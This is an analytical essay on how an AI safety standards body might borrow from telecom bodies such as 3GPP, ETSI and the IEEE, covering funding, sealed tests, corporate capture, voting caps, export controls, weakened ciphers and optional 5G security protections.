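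The obvious way to fund an AI standards body is through dues, which ETSI already collects from its members on a scale that rises with turnover. An equal split among the six developers would come to about $4 million each. That is probably small compared with the cost of complying, since monitoring like OpenAI's alone uses a lot of computing power. A telecom body can leave much of the cost of technical work to companies that expect royalties, but an AI body would have to collect enough to pay for that work.

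If dues fund the body, a developer that pays a sixth of the budget can threaten to leave when it dislikes a test. To prevent this, members could commit their money several years ahead, or a government could make dues compulsory for every developer above a certain size. The body should also use part of the money to pay independent experts. Royalties never funded anyone to represent phone users at 3GPP, and academics can't attend quarterly meetings and rewrite tests in between without pay.

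Staffing the work may be harder than funding it. Few people can write these safety tests, and developers can outbid almost anyone to hire them. Developers could lend staff to the standards body, as telecom companies do, but those staff would return to employers whose models have to pass the tests they wrote.

### Tests and safeguards that can't be published

A patent lets a telecom company publish its invention and still charge for it. ETSI's confidentiality rules reflect this by letting anyone inspect what a member submits to a committee, unless the chair has accepted it as confidential. Even then, the confidentiality ends when ETSI publishes the material in a standard. ETSI's patent policy doesn't cover trade secrets.

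Much of what an AI developer could contribute loses its value once it is published. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A detailed description of a filter helps people who want to get past it. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may also reveal which steps are hardest, so publishing it could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

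The body could publish the test method and have an independent tester keep the questions secret. The public document would describe the skills to test, the computing budget, the scoring and the pass mark, and give a few harmless examples. The tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so that developers could later confirm that nobody had changed the test to fail them. Once the body retired a set of questions, it could release any that were safe to publish.

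Test questions become less secret each time they are used, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers can record what the tester asks. If the tester draws 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000 for each test, one test exposes 10% of the pool and ten tests expose about 65%. The tester would therefore need to keep writing new questions or run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor. Developers may resist the second option, since a copy of the model, their most valuable asset, would leave their control.

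A sealed test is also harder to criticise. Any 3GPP member who finds a mistake in a specification can file a change request, but members couldn't do that for test questions they haven't seen. A small group of reviewers with no stake in any developer could read the sealed questions and hear complaints about them. This would require a lot of trust in a few people, some of whom would probably need security clearances to review questions about biological weapons. For most other tests, a developer could reasonably insist on seeing the questions its model failed, provided the tester then replaced them.

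### When a developer's own method becomes the rule

A developer could gain a lot if its own safeguard became compulsory, even without royalties. It would already have the software and trained staff, while its rivals would have to build or buy them. If it sold the safeguard as a service, the rule would also bring it customers. Telecom bodies are familiar with this problem. According to Pocknell and Djavaherian, competition agencies warned ETSI more than thirty years ago about members jointly choosing some technologies and excluding others.

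A standards body can avoid much of this by specifying a result instead of a method, as the ITU does with its performance requirements. An AI body might require that skilled testers fail to get useful weapons advice from the model within a fixed number of hours. Each developer could then choose the cheapest filter that works and keep it secret. Results are harder to specify for a company's internal security, so the body may have to name particular practices there.

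Tests are harder to handle, because a developer that contributes one has already seen the questions. Its own model should be tested on different questions of similar difficulty. A developer is also likely to offer tests that its models do well on, so the body should try each proposed test on several companies' models before adopting it. ETSI requires its members to point out relevant patents, and the body could go further by requiring members to disclose any patent, product or investment that would benefit from their proposal.

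The body still needs to give developers a reason to share their best work. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards depends on their cost, so a licence fee or a secret design would make Anthropic less likely to copy a rival's. Credit is one cheap reward. If safety practices attract employees, as Amodei reports, a developer gains when the common document names it as the source of a safeguard that everyone uses. Credit also avoids a problem with royalties, which give a patent owner a reason to defend an old standard until the patent expires. Kang cites evidence that standards with essential patents are less likely to be replaced, but an AI body would need to replace its tests every few months.

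## How dominant firms and states gain influence, and what limits it

A company that expects royalties from a standard can afford to send dozens of engineers to write it, while a small manufacturer may send nobody. 3GPP gives both the same formal rights, but the largest companies write much of the text, supply most of the chairs and can hold several votes each. An AI standards body would start out even more lopsided, because a few developers employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.

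### Contributions and delegates

According to PYMNTS, 3GPP's members submitted almost a million written contributions between the start of work on 5G and October 2023, and a handful of companies wrote a large share of them. A group usually starts from the documents submitted to it, so a company that has a proposal ready for every open question can influence all the answers. A company with two engineers can only work on some of the questions.

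ABI Research's *The Foremost Mobile Network Equipment Vendors are Leading the 3GPP Standardization Process* ranked companies from 2009 to 2012 on measures such as contributions, approved contributions and chairs held. Six companies, including Ericsson and Huawei, made the top ten on every measure.

These rankings are a poor guide to who shaped the technology. Qualcomm (2022) points out that one contribution may contain a key part of the system's design while another corrects a spelling mistake. It also objects to counting only approved contributions, because a standard is more than a collection of approved documents. Qualcomm has a stake in how people measure leadership, but the objection is sound. A company can inflate its count by splitting one change into five documents, and counts miss informal influence, such as privately talking a rival out of a bad idea.

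Attendance is easier to measure. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) compiles 202,451 attendance records from 3GPP meetings between 1999 and early 2019, and lists who chaired each meeting. The table gives its figures for 2014 to 2017.

| Group | Share of attendees | Share of chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest companies | 25% | 45% |
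| Twenty largest companies | 52% | 82% |
| Residents of Europe | 34% | 59% |
| Residents of North America | 24% | 17% |
| Residents of China | 19% | 8% |

The five companies are Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, which the researchers picked for their attendance at several standards bodies, including the IETF. They counted vice-chairs and the temporary heads of new groups as chairs. They assigned people to regions by where they lived, which they inferred largely from phone numbers. A Huawei engineer in Munich therefore counts as European, and the table doesn't show how many chairs worked for Chinese companies.

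### Why large companies supply the chairs

Companies want their employees to chair groups because the chair decides whether a group has reached consensus and whether to hold a vote. But chairs are also unusually well qualified. In the same data, the average 3GPP chair had already been to 113 meetings, twice as many as the average attendee, and had about 15 important patents from the previous four years, compared with four for the average attendee.

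Baron and Kanevskaia tried to separate the effect of a person's employer from that of their own experience and patents on who becomes a chair at 3GPP. For 110 appointments, they compared each new chair with everyone who had attended that group's meetings in the preceding year. Before any adjustment, someone from the five largest companies had about 3.6 times the odds of becoming chair as someone from a company outside the top twenty. After they adjusted for experience and patents, the ratio fell to about two, and neither of the two estimates behind it was statistically significant. Each extra meeting of the group that a person had attended in the past year raised their odds by about 77%.

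So 3GPP's members seem to choose people for their experience rather than the size of their employer. But experience costs money, since somebody has to pay for 113 trips, and a company without experienced people can hire them. Baron and Kanevskaia accept that an employer may be responsible for much of a person's record. Their research centre has received money from Qualcomm, Intel and others, which matters because the result is fairly favourable to large companies.

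The comparison with the IETF is more surprising because engineers there are supposed to speak for themselves, not for their employers. After similar adjustments, someone from one of the five largest companies still had about twice the odds of someone from another top-twenty company. An AI standards body that seated experts "in a personal capacity" shouldn't assume that their employers would have no influence.

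The chair of a standards committee can harm a company even without a vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. In 1971, a maker of devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low faced a new competitor, Hydrolevel. One of the maker's executives was vice-chair of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chair helped draft a question to ASME about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chair then wrote an answer that made them sound unsafe. The maker's salespeople showed the answer to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law.

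This case is closer to AI than most telecom disputes are, because it concerned safety and the damage came from a letter interpreting the code. Developers will often ask an AI standards body whether a particular safeguard satisfies a requirement. If a rival's employee writes the answer, the rival could use it to exclude the developer without changing the requirement.

### Affiliates and allies

A corporate group can register several subsidiaries with 3GPP, and each gets its own vote once it has attended enough meetings. 3GPP accepts that these subsidiaries vote together. According to a note in its rules, a member may vote by proxy even when its own delegate is in the room, which is "sometimes useful for coordinating company positions".

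Companies also gather support outside 3GPP. A 2008 study by Aija Leiponen, cited in Baron and Gupta's *Unpacking 3GPP Standards*, found that belonging to outside industry consortia helped firms get their change requests accepted by 3GPP. It is hard to know how much of this is influence, though, because companies that already agree are more likely to join the same consortium. Consortium members may also bring better proposals because they have already debated them.

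### A working group suspended for dominance

The best-known case of alleged capture in this field happened outside 3GPP, in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards such as Wi-Fi. In late 2002, its 802.20 working group began designing a mobile broadband system. Members voted as individuals, so a company could gain votes by sending more employees and consultants.

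By early 2006 the group had adopted a draft that relied heavily on Qualcomm technology. Intel and Motorola, which had invested in a rival system, appealed, complaining that the group had rushed the choice and left them too little time to prepare proposals. Critics also accused the chair, who had consulted for Qualcomm, of favouring the company. In June 2006 the IEEE's standards board suspended all the group's work until October, citing a lack of transparency and possible "dominance".

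The board then replaced the group's officers with people who had no stake in the outcome. That didn't settle the argument over votes, so in 2007 the IEEE gave each company in this group one vote, however many people it sent. The group finished its standard in 2008, but by then the industry had largely committed to other technologies, and hardly anybody built 802.20 products.

The companies that complained also stood to benefit from a long delay to 802.20. An AI standards body would face the same problem. If it couldn't investigate accusations of dominance, one developer could take over a group, but if every accusation stopped the work, a developer could use accusations to delay a test it disliked. Keeping the existing requirement, or a strict default, in force during an investigation would help.

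### Two codes for 5G

In the 2016 dispute over 5G's error-correcting codes, the largest companies checked each other's influence. These codes add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the companies that wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented at MIT around 1960. Huawei led support for polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published less than a decade earlier. A smaller group wanted to improve the turbo codes used in 3G and 4G.

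An LDPC decoder can do many calculations at once, which suits large amounts of data at high speed. Polar codes do well on short messages, such as the control messages that tell a phone when to transmit. At a meeting in Lisbon in October, the radio group chose LDPC for long blocks of data. In Reno in November, after an argument that lasted into the night, it chose LDPC for short blocks as well, and polar codes for control messages.

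Each side could claim a success, and both could hope for patent income. The drawback was that every 5G phone needs decoders for two kinds of code. As in the 1998 settlement over 3G, the engineers had something they could divide between the sides, and this time the division also made reasonable technical sense. No company had enough support to impose its own code everywhere, though Huawei and Qualcomm each had enough to make the others bargain.

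In 2018 Chinese social media users accused Lenovo, a Chinese computer and phone maker, of betraying Huawei in these meetings two years earlier. Lenovo had supported LDPC for long data blocks in Lisbon and polar codes in Reno, judging each proposal separately as 3GPP expects members to do. Its founder still had to defend the company in an open letter, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support. Any company that votes against its country's champion now has to consider the risk of a similar public backlash.

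### TruePosition's lawsuit

TruePosition, an American company, sold equipment that helped emergency services locate callers by comparing when a phone's signal reached several receivers in the network. 3GPP had included this method in earlier standards, but the first version of its 4G location standard replaced it with one in which the phone compares signals from several base stations.

In July 2011 TruePosition sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, together with 3GPP and ETSI. It alleged that the three companies had conspired to keep its method out and that their employees had used their positions as chairs to do so, for instance by applying the rules on deadlines and documents unevenly. A federal court dismissed the first complaint in January 2012 because it didn't contain enough facts to suggest an agreement between the companies. TruePosition filed a more detailed complaint, and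 in August the judge let the case go ahead.

The case ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the chairs had abused their positions. Baron and Kanevskaia note that the governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI had not considered the chair's decisions a breach of their procedures. 3GPP later added TruePosition's method to the 4G standard in Release 11, but a delay of a release or two can be very expensive for a company with one main product.

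### The limits 3GPP has adopted

Old versions of 3GPP's rules can be used to date its safeguards. The version published in October 2012 already required the top-level chair to be strictly impartial, but it didn't mention training in competition law or include a reminder to be read out at Project Co-ordination Group meetings.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | New competition-law requirements, including training for chairs and a duty to exhaust internal appeals before suing |
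| February 2024 | A cap on votes from the same corporate group |
| February 2025 | Leaders' regional labels follow their company's headquarters, with limits on leaders who share a label |
| January 2026 | Updated requirements for regular competition-law training |

The first set of changes came three years after TruePosition sued, which was probably not a coincidence. The changes protected 3GPP as well as its smaller members, since the duty to exhaust appeals makes it slower to take 3GPP to court. By August 2019, 3GPP had its partners train leaders at least once a year, and meetings of the top group opened with a reminder that the leadership would be impartial. The technical groups open with a similar reminder. These reminders probably do little to stop a chair who is determined to be partial, but they give an engineer who objects something to cite.

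Leaders serve two-year terms. After two consecutive terms, a chair can stand again only if nobody else has come forward by a deadline about two weeks before the meeting. They can still become vice-chair of the same group or chair of another.

Under 3GPP's rules, a group's chair and vice-chairs should not come from the same region or corporate group if there are other candidates. 3GPP uses the ITU's three world regions, which put China, Japan, South Korea and India together. A main technical group can have four leaders, in which case at least two must come from the same region.

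The 2025 rules added a label for the regional partner to which the headquarters of a candidate's company belongs. Before that, a Chinese or American company could nominate a candidate through a European subsidiary, and the candidate could count as European. A working group has up to three leaders, and no more than two may now share a label. If two have shared a label for four years, no more than one leader may have that label for the next four. These limits don't apply if there are no other candidates.

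In September 2022, 3GPP still had a rule that successive chairs of a technical group should not come from the same region, regional partner or corporate group. By January 2026, its article on elections no longer contained that rule. The new rules prevent one country's companies from filling all the posts at once, but a company can now supply one chair after another, and so keep the most powerful post, as long as its candidates win elections.

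### How much a cap of 16 constrains

Since February 2024, a corporate group has been able to cast at most 16 votes in a ballot, and at most eight through any one Organizational Partner. To cast all 16, a group needs subsidiaries in at least two of the seven partners, which is easy for a multinational.

Because a proposal needs 71%, a corporate group that votes as a bloc is most powerful when it wants to stop something.

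| Corporate groups voting no with 16 votes each | Largest ballot they can block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 votes |
| 2 | 110 votes |
| 3 | 165 votes |
| 4 | 220 votes |

Before the cap, a hypothetical company with 25 voting subsidiaries could have blocked a ballot of up to 86 votes. Now it can block only ballots of up to 55, so the cap reduces its power in large groups but not in small ones. Sixteen independent companies would still have to act together to match its voting power.

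Keeping the votes also takes few people. A member stays on the voting list if it attends one in every three in-person meetings, and a delegate may represent a different subsidiary each time. Once all 16 subsidiaries have qualified, six delegates at each meeting can keep them all on the list. With proxies, three people can cast all 16 votes.

A larger gap is that the cap applies only to formal votes. Under its rules, 3GPP uses corporate groups solely to work out voting rights, so four subsidiaries of one company could apparently provide the four supporters that a new piece of work needs. The cap also doesn't stop 20 subsidiaries of one company from raising their hands when a chair asks for a show of hands to test for consensus. A good chair will notice if they do, but members settle most technical questions this way. The cap probably matters most in elections for chairs, where formal votes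 are more common.

Influence also depends on how 3GPP defines a group. Companies belong to the same group if they appear in the same consolidated accounts. China Mobile and China Unicom both belong to the Chinese state but publish separate accounts, so they count as separate groups. Companies declare their own groups, and a company that declares nothing counts as a group of one. The Project Co-ordination Group does, however, oversee the declarations.

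### Chinese and Western companies in one body

China once tried to reduce its dependence on foreign technology by developing its own versions of 3G and 4G. It now encourages its companies to help write international standards instead, as *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes. By the late 2010s, Huawei had become the first company to have the most attendees at all three of 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group.

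This alarmed American officials. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that Chinese employees in leadership positions might steer the ITU and 3GPP towards standards that favoured their own companies. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021) described growing concern among policymakers, partly over reports of manipulation.

The evidence on China's influence varies by standards body. China has become the most active participant at the two largest general standards organisations, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, according to Barrett's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*. The United States Studies Centre's *Report calls for reinforcing international standards bodies to counter growing concerns* adds that the United States and its allies have become less involved. But the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing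 the future* (2021) judged that China's representation was far from disproportionate, and at 3GPP, the IETF and the Wi-Fi group, people living in China held a smaller share of the chair positions than of the seats. A country that starts with almost no positions can increase them many times over and still have fewer than its share.

Huawei is a partial exception, since its employees hold more than their share of chairs, as do those of Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* also reports that Huawei has hired far more people with experience of standards meetings than any other company, so more of its employees should become chairs in future.

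Even so, Chinese and Western companies have kept working in 3GPP, mostly because each wants to sell into a market that uses the same standard. 3GPP has also adjusted its rules to keep them there. Hayes's *Procedures for the New Age* reports that when the pandemic kept many members away from meetings, 3GPP let companies earn votes online. In March 2022, it also paused formal votes for two meetings of each group so that companies that had missed the chance to earn votes could qualify. 3GPP also created exemptions that cover all members of one regional partner for a given meeting, which suited a period when China still had strict travel rules and much of Europe had dropped them.

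### What export controls did to the meetings

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Companies then needed a licence to supply Huawei with most American technology, including technical information. An American engineer who explained a design to a colleague from Huawei might therefore have been breaking the law.

For a short time that year, 3GPP's chairs had to open their meetings with a statement about complying with American export rules. The IEEE briefly barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. 3GPP could continue because the rules don't cover published information, and it publishes its members' contributions online. It was less clear what people could discuss in corridors or unpublished drafts. American companies complained that their engineers were keeping quiet to be safe while Huawei's kept talking, so a measure against Huawei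 had increased its influence in meetings.

The Commerce Department issued an exemption in June 2020 that let companies share certain technology with Huawei for standards work. In September 2022, it extended the exemption to other listed companies and to more kinds of technology. The government took more than three years to fix a problem it hadn't intended to create. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* argues that such restrictions, like Chinese state support, also interfere with a private process and could split the world's standards in two.

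### How a few developers could dominate an AI body

All these channels would exist in an AI standards body, and some would allow more influence. Large companies can already produce written contributions easily, and an AI model can draft 100 proposed changes to a test overnight. A small group of independent experts couldn't read them all, let alone answer them. The body could limit each member to a few proposals per meeting, with exceptions only for correcting errors in a test already in use.

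Independent chairs would be hard to find. If the body chose the most experienced candidates, as 3GPP's members do, developers' employees would run most groups. The body would do better to pay people to chair full-time and require them to give up any job or shares in the industry. It would lose some expertise, but a chair doesn't have to design the test and can ask the developers' engineers to explain it.

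A limit of one vote per corporate group would be simpler than 3GPP's cap, but the definition of a group would need more care. Google owns part of Anthropic but doesn't include Anthropic in its consolidated accounts, so 3GPP's definition would treat them as unrelated. Together they could block any proposal in a body of six developers. They often disagree, though, and it would be unfair to assume they would vote together. The body could at least make members disclose such stakes. It could also count two members as one group when either owns more than, say, 10% of the other.

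Developers could also capture the body without breaking any rule. Suppose most members run their models on their own computers and sell access to them. They might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. The requirement might be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Applied to weaker models, it would mainly remove cheap competitors, and the members who gained could still give a plausible safety reason for it. Outside experts should therefore decide how dangerous a model must be before such a rule applies.

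### With or without Chinese developers

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a rule about open weights would apply largely to developers who might not be members. A standards body without them could still work on measures that help its members regardless of what outsiders do, such as protecting models from theft and sharing incident reports.

Safeguards against misuse are different, because someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model that is capable enough. If an unprotected open-weight model reaches the same capability six months later, filters on the leading models delay that person by about six months. The delay is valuable if governments and companies use it, for example to fix software flaws before attackers find them. But it doesn't solve the problem, and that would give members a standing excuse to weaken their own rules.

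Open weights do make testing easier for a standards body, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and measure what it can do without the developer's permission. Outsiders can test a closed American model only if its developer gives them access. The body could publish its results for the Chinese models alongside those for its members' models, and cloud companies and other customers could take them into account. But these tests come after release, when nobody can take the model back, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

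A body that included Chinese developers could ask for tests before release. There is some precedent for such cooperation. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Eight months later, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List. The exemption for standards work would probably let American engineers discuss a public test method with Zhipu's staff. But the exemption is meant for standards that a body intends to publish, so it would do little to help them discuss secret test questions about pathogens or details of how a developer guards its models.

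Voting would also cause trouble. If three Chinese developers joined six American ones, a proposal would need seven of the nine votes. The Americans couldn't pass anything without a Chinese vote, so the three Chinese developers could block any proposal together. Any three American developers could do the same, but politicians in Washington would notice only the Chinese veto. Beijing would object if American companies and independent experts from allied countries could outvote the Chinese companies. In mobile telecom, both governments accepted such risks because their companies wanted to sell phones. A common safety test would bring much less commercial gain, and each government suspects that the other would use it to slow down its rivals.

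Full membership for Chinese developers therefore looks politically unrealistic at present, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. They might still be able to join the groups that write public documents, such as definitions, incident forms and general test methods. Each country's own body could then adopt the text, as 3GPP's regional partners do. Each side would keep its own sealed questions and test its own companies' models. The two testers could first run the public method on the same open-weight model and compare results to check whether they measure the same thing. For closed models, each government would still have to rely on a report from the other country's tester, and would want a way to detect a false one.

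## What telecom bodies did when the subject was security or health

Phone users have no reserved seats in 3GPP, but its decisions affect whether a stranger can listen to their calls or track their location. Its security work is therefore a better precedent for AI safety than most of its radio engineering. On health, 3GPP's members never had to agree on a safe level of radiation because other bodies set it.

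### The group responsible for security

3GPP's security working group, SA3, handles security and privacy, according to StandICT.eu's *3GPP TSG SA WG3*. It sets requirements, specifies protocols and makes sure suitable encryption algorithms are available. According to Ericsson, it also studies the features that other groups develop and adds security requirements where necessary. Company delegates do this work, as they do elsewhere in 3GPP.

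3GPP's security working group first met in London in February 1999. Its draft terms of reference required it to consider the "needs and aspirations of users, operators, regulators and manufacturers" and to accommodate regional differences in regulation as far as practicable (3GPP, 1999). 3GPP's *TSG SA WG3 (Security)* describes the aim as at least matching the security of 2G and improving on it "wherever feasible". So a new generation should be at least as secure as the old one, but the members decide how much better it needs to be.

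SA3 works on protecting calls, but one of its subgroups also specifies lawful interception, which lets police and intelligence services obtain communications from an operator when the law allows it. These tasks conflict less than they seem to, because interception takes place inside the operator's network and doesn't require a weak cipher on the radio link. A weak cipher makes it easier for anyone nearby with the right receiver to listen. Governments have nevertheless wanted both interception and weak ciphers.

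### Ciphers weak enough to export

GSM encrypted calls between the phone and the base station with the A5/1 cipher. Many countries received a weaker export version, A5/2, which researchers broke in 1999. In 2003, Barkan, Biham and Keller showed that A5/2 also endangered people whose networks used A5/1. A phone used the same key with both ciphers, so an attacker with a fake base station could make the phone switch to A5/2, work out the key, and decrypt a call that A5/1 had protected.

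ETSI's cipher experts designed another algorithm, GEA-1, in 1998 for 2G's mobile data service. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it, according to *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021). Under the design requirements, the cipher had to be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, and as strong as that allowed.

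GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, which can take 2⁶⁴ values, or about 18 billion billion. Beierle and his colleagues found a way to break the cipher in about 2⁴⁰ steps, or 1.1 trillion, so it offers only 40-bit security. At a billion steps per second, their attack would take 18 minutes, while trying every key would take about 585 years.

The weakness is in how the cipher starts. It uses the key to fill three registers, which are rows of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The first and third hold 64 bits between them, so they should have nearly 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but in GEA-1 they have only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can calculate the output of every possible state of the second register in advance and store the results in a 44.5-gigabyte table. For each of the 2⁴⁰ states of the other two, the attacker works out what the second register must have produced and looks for it in the table. A match reveals the key. The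 attacker needs to know roughly eight bytes of the original message, which is often easy because many messages begin the same way.

To test whether the weakness could be accidental, the team tried a million random variations of the registers' internal connections. In the weakest variation, the two registers could still start in 2⁵⁵ states (Leurent 2022, *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*), about 33,000 times as many as in GEA-1. A second team, Amzaleg and Dinur, also presumes in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* that the designers hid the weakness on purpose.

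The design documents don't specify which export rules GEA-1 had to meet, so it is harder to say which government its designers were trying to satisfy. A French decree of 1998 relaxed the rules for encryption that anyone could break by trying 2⁴⁰ keys, which matches GEA-1 suspiciously well. But that exemption covered use and import, not export, and the same decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones.

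ETSI kept the GEA-1 algorithm secret, so outside researchers couldn't check the official finding that it protected adequately against eavesdropping. In 2011 Nohl and Melette reverse-engineered it and demonstrated an attack on stage. ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but Beierle's team still found it in current Android phones and iPhones eight years later, according to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). By then it was no longer a serious threat, because most data travelled over 4G with additional encryption. ETSI also decided to remove the successor, GEA-2, which showed no sign of deliberate weakening but took only about 2⁴⁵ steps to break.

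Governments could put similar pressure on an AI standards body. A government might want a pass mark low enough for its own leading developer, or an exemption for models its armed forces use. The body might not be able to refuse, just as GEA-1's designers couldn't ignore export law. But it could insist on writing every exception into the public document, as 3GPP does with lawful interception. Sealed test questions would be more vulnerable to hidden interference, so their reviewers should come from several countries.

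### What 5G improved, and what it left to operators

SA3 started work on 5G security in 2016 and published the first version of its main specification in June 2018, according to *Security in 5G Specifications* (Milenkovic and Dekker, 2021), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency. 3GPP was still revising the security specification for the first 5G release in July 2026, as the title page of ETSI's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* (2026) shows.

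The best-known improvement conceals the subscriber's identity. Every SIM card has a permanent number, which 4G phones will send unencrypted if a base station requests it. An attacker can set up a fake base station, known as an IMSI catcher, and find out which phones are nearby. A 5G phone can encrypt the number with a key published by its home operator, and only that operator can decrypt it. This fix entered the specifications 27 years after the first commercial GSM service.

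5G also extends integrity protection, which detects whether someone has altered a message in transit. Encryption doesn't always prevent such changes. Milenkovic and Dekker describe an attack on 4G that changed encrypted data so that a phone's request for a website's address went to a malicious server. In 5G, integrity protection can cover the user's own data as well as the signalling messages that control the connection.

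But operators don't have to use all of these protections. The table follows 3GPP's *Security requirements and features*, a chapter of the 5G security specification.

| Protection on the radio link | Must the operator use it? |
|---|---|
| Encryption of the permanent identity | No, the home operator decides |
| Encryption of user data | No, but it should wherever regulations permit |
| Encryption of signalling | No, but it should wherever regulations permit |
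| Integrity protection of signalling | Yes, with listed exceptions |
| Integrity protection of user data | No |

Phones and base stations must support encryption and integrity protection for both signalling and user data, even where their use is optional. Requiring support addresses a compatibility problem, since neither device can use a cipher that the other lacks. Getting operators to switch the protections on is more like the AI safety problem, because the operator bears the cost and few customers notice the difference. 3GPP says that integrity protection for user data makes packets larger and gives phones and base stations more to process. Some countries also restrict encryption, so a rule requiring its use could have conflicted with national law.

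Manufacturers see the specifications in a similar way. Ericsson's *A guide to 5G network security 2.0* (2021) explains that the specifications mainly exist to make the network's functions work together, and that they are only one aspect of a network's security. Certification covers some network equipment, but operators still choose many of the settings.

To fill this gap, European governments agreed in January 2020 on a set of 5G security measures, one of which calls on each country to ensure that operators also implement the optional protections. Milenkovic and Dekker wrote their guide to help national authorities do this. They cite a report that some operators had ignored mandatory 4G protections when these were expensive, so even a compulsory rule may not be enough.

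An AI standards body would face the same choice between requiring developers to build a safeguard and requiring them to use it. A rule that every model must have a filter against weapons requests would achieve little if developers could switch it off for large customers. The body should specify which customers may have the filter removed, and developers should report how many customers have had it removed.

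### Which protections operators have switched on

*European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023) analyzed signals recorded in six Spanish cities from two operators' 5G networks, both of which still relied on a 4G core. Neither operator used the optional protections that encrypt permanent identities and protect the integrity of user data. Both encrypted user data almost everywhere, although this was also optional. Operators had been encrypting data since 2G, so this was probably a smaller step than adopting the newer protections.

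Three years later, much the same team tested three operators using a fake base station and the researchers' own phones (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026, *5G-Shark*). By then, two of the operators also had "standalone" 5G, which uses a 5G core network.

| Operator and network | Permanent identity | Successive temporary identities |
|---|---|---|
| A, standalone | Encrypted | Easy to link |
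| A, with 4G core | Exposed | Easy to link |
| B, standalone | Encrypted | Linkable about half the time |
| B, with 4G core | Exposed | Easy to link |
| C, with 4G core | Exposed | Hard to link |

On the standalone networks, only one case, involving an older SIM card, still exposed the permanent identity. This is progress, because earlier studies had often found no concealment at all. A network also gives each phone temporary identity numbers so that the phone rarely has to send its permanent one. If each new number is only slightly higher than the last, an observer can guess that both belong to the same phone and keep following it. 3GPP requires networks to replace these numbers regularly, but the stronger methods for choosing them are optional. Operator C handled temporary identities well even on an older network.

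The results also show a drawback of launching 5G early on a 4G core, since customers got faster data years before their identities were concealed. An AI body that published part of a requirement early would have to make sure it wasn't postponing the part that protected outsiders.

### Flaws that compliance doesn't fix

A fake base station works because a phone obeys certain messages before verifying the network. In the 2026 tests, Lasierra and colleagues sent a Samsung Galaxy S23 various messages refusing it a 5G connection. Most of them made the phone fall back to 4G, where its identity is no longer concealed. This behaviour follows 3GPP's specifications, so an operator can't prevent it just by following them more carefully. Other messages made the phone retry endlessly or froze its modem because of faults in the manufacturer's implementation of the standard.

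A phone is only as private as the oldest network it still accepts. Similarly, when an AI product passes some requests to an older model, testers should check what an attacker could gain by triggering that switch.

In 2018 Basin and colleagues examined 5G's login procedure in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*. They translated the procedure and its security goals into mathematics, then used a program called Tamarin to search for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker defeat a goal. They found that some critical goals held only under assumptions that the standard didn't state. They also confirmed that an attacker could still track a phone whose identity was encrypted.

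An attacker can record a login challenge that the network sends to a phone and later replay it to phones in another place. The original phone replies that the challenge is out of date, while other phones reply that it is invalid. This difference lets the attacker recognize the phone without learning the subscriber's number.

3GPP has been slow to respond to this weakness. *Privacy-preserving authentication for military 5G networks* (2025) still identifies the predictable counter behind these replies as a major cause of 5G's privacy problems. The paper proposes that the phone add a random number of its own, so that every phone rejects a replayed challenge in the same way. The researchers had not yet taken the idea to 3GPP's working groups. They expect the extra computing to be negligible and older equipment to keep working, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why the problem has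 lasted.

Mistakes in a common standard also spread widely. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *CellularS2-Bench* that a design flaw in a 3GPP specification can reach mobile networks worldwide. If every AI developer relied on the same test for dangerous skills, they would all miss any skill it failed to detect. An AI body should therefore pay outsiders to attack a draft test before the freeze, and encourage developers to keep running their own tests.

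### Who decides how much radiation is safe

Phones transmit radio waves next to people's heads, and strong enough radio waves heat the body. The limits on this exposure come from outside 3GPP. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body that bars its members from working for industry, publishes guidelines, and an IEEE committee that includes industry engineers publishes a standard. National regulators draw on these documents to set binding limits.

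ICNIRP starts from 4 watts per kilogram averaged over the whole body, the level at which it thinks heating could become harmful, and divides it by 50 to get a limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram for the general public. For the head, it recommends at most 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over 10 grams of tissue. The American limit for phones is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram.

3GPP's engineers work within such limits. For example, their radio specifications let a phone transmit below its normal maximum power when it has to reduce a person's exposure. The engineers can argue about the best way to do this without having to agree on how much heating is safe, and a manufacturer can't get a looser limit by refusing to agree in a 3GPP meeting.

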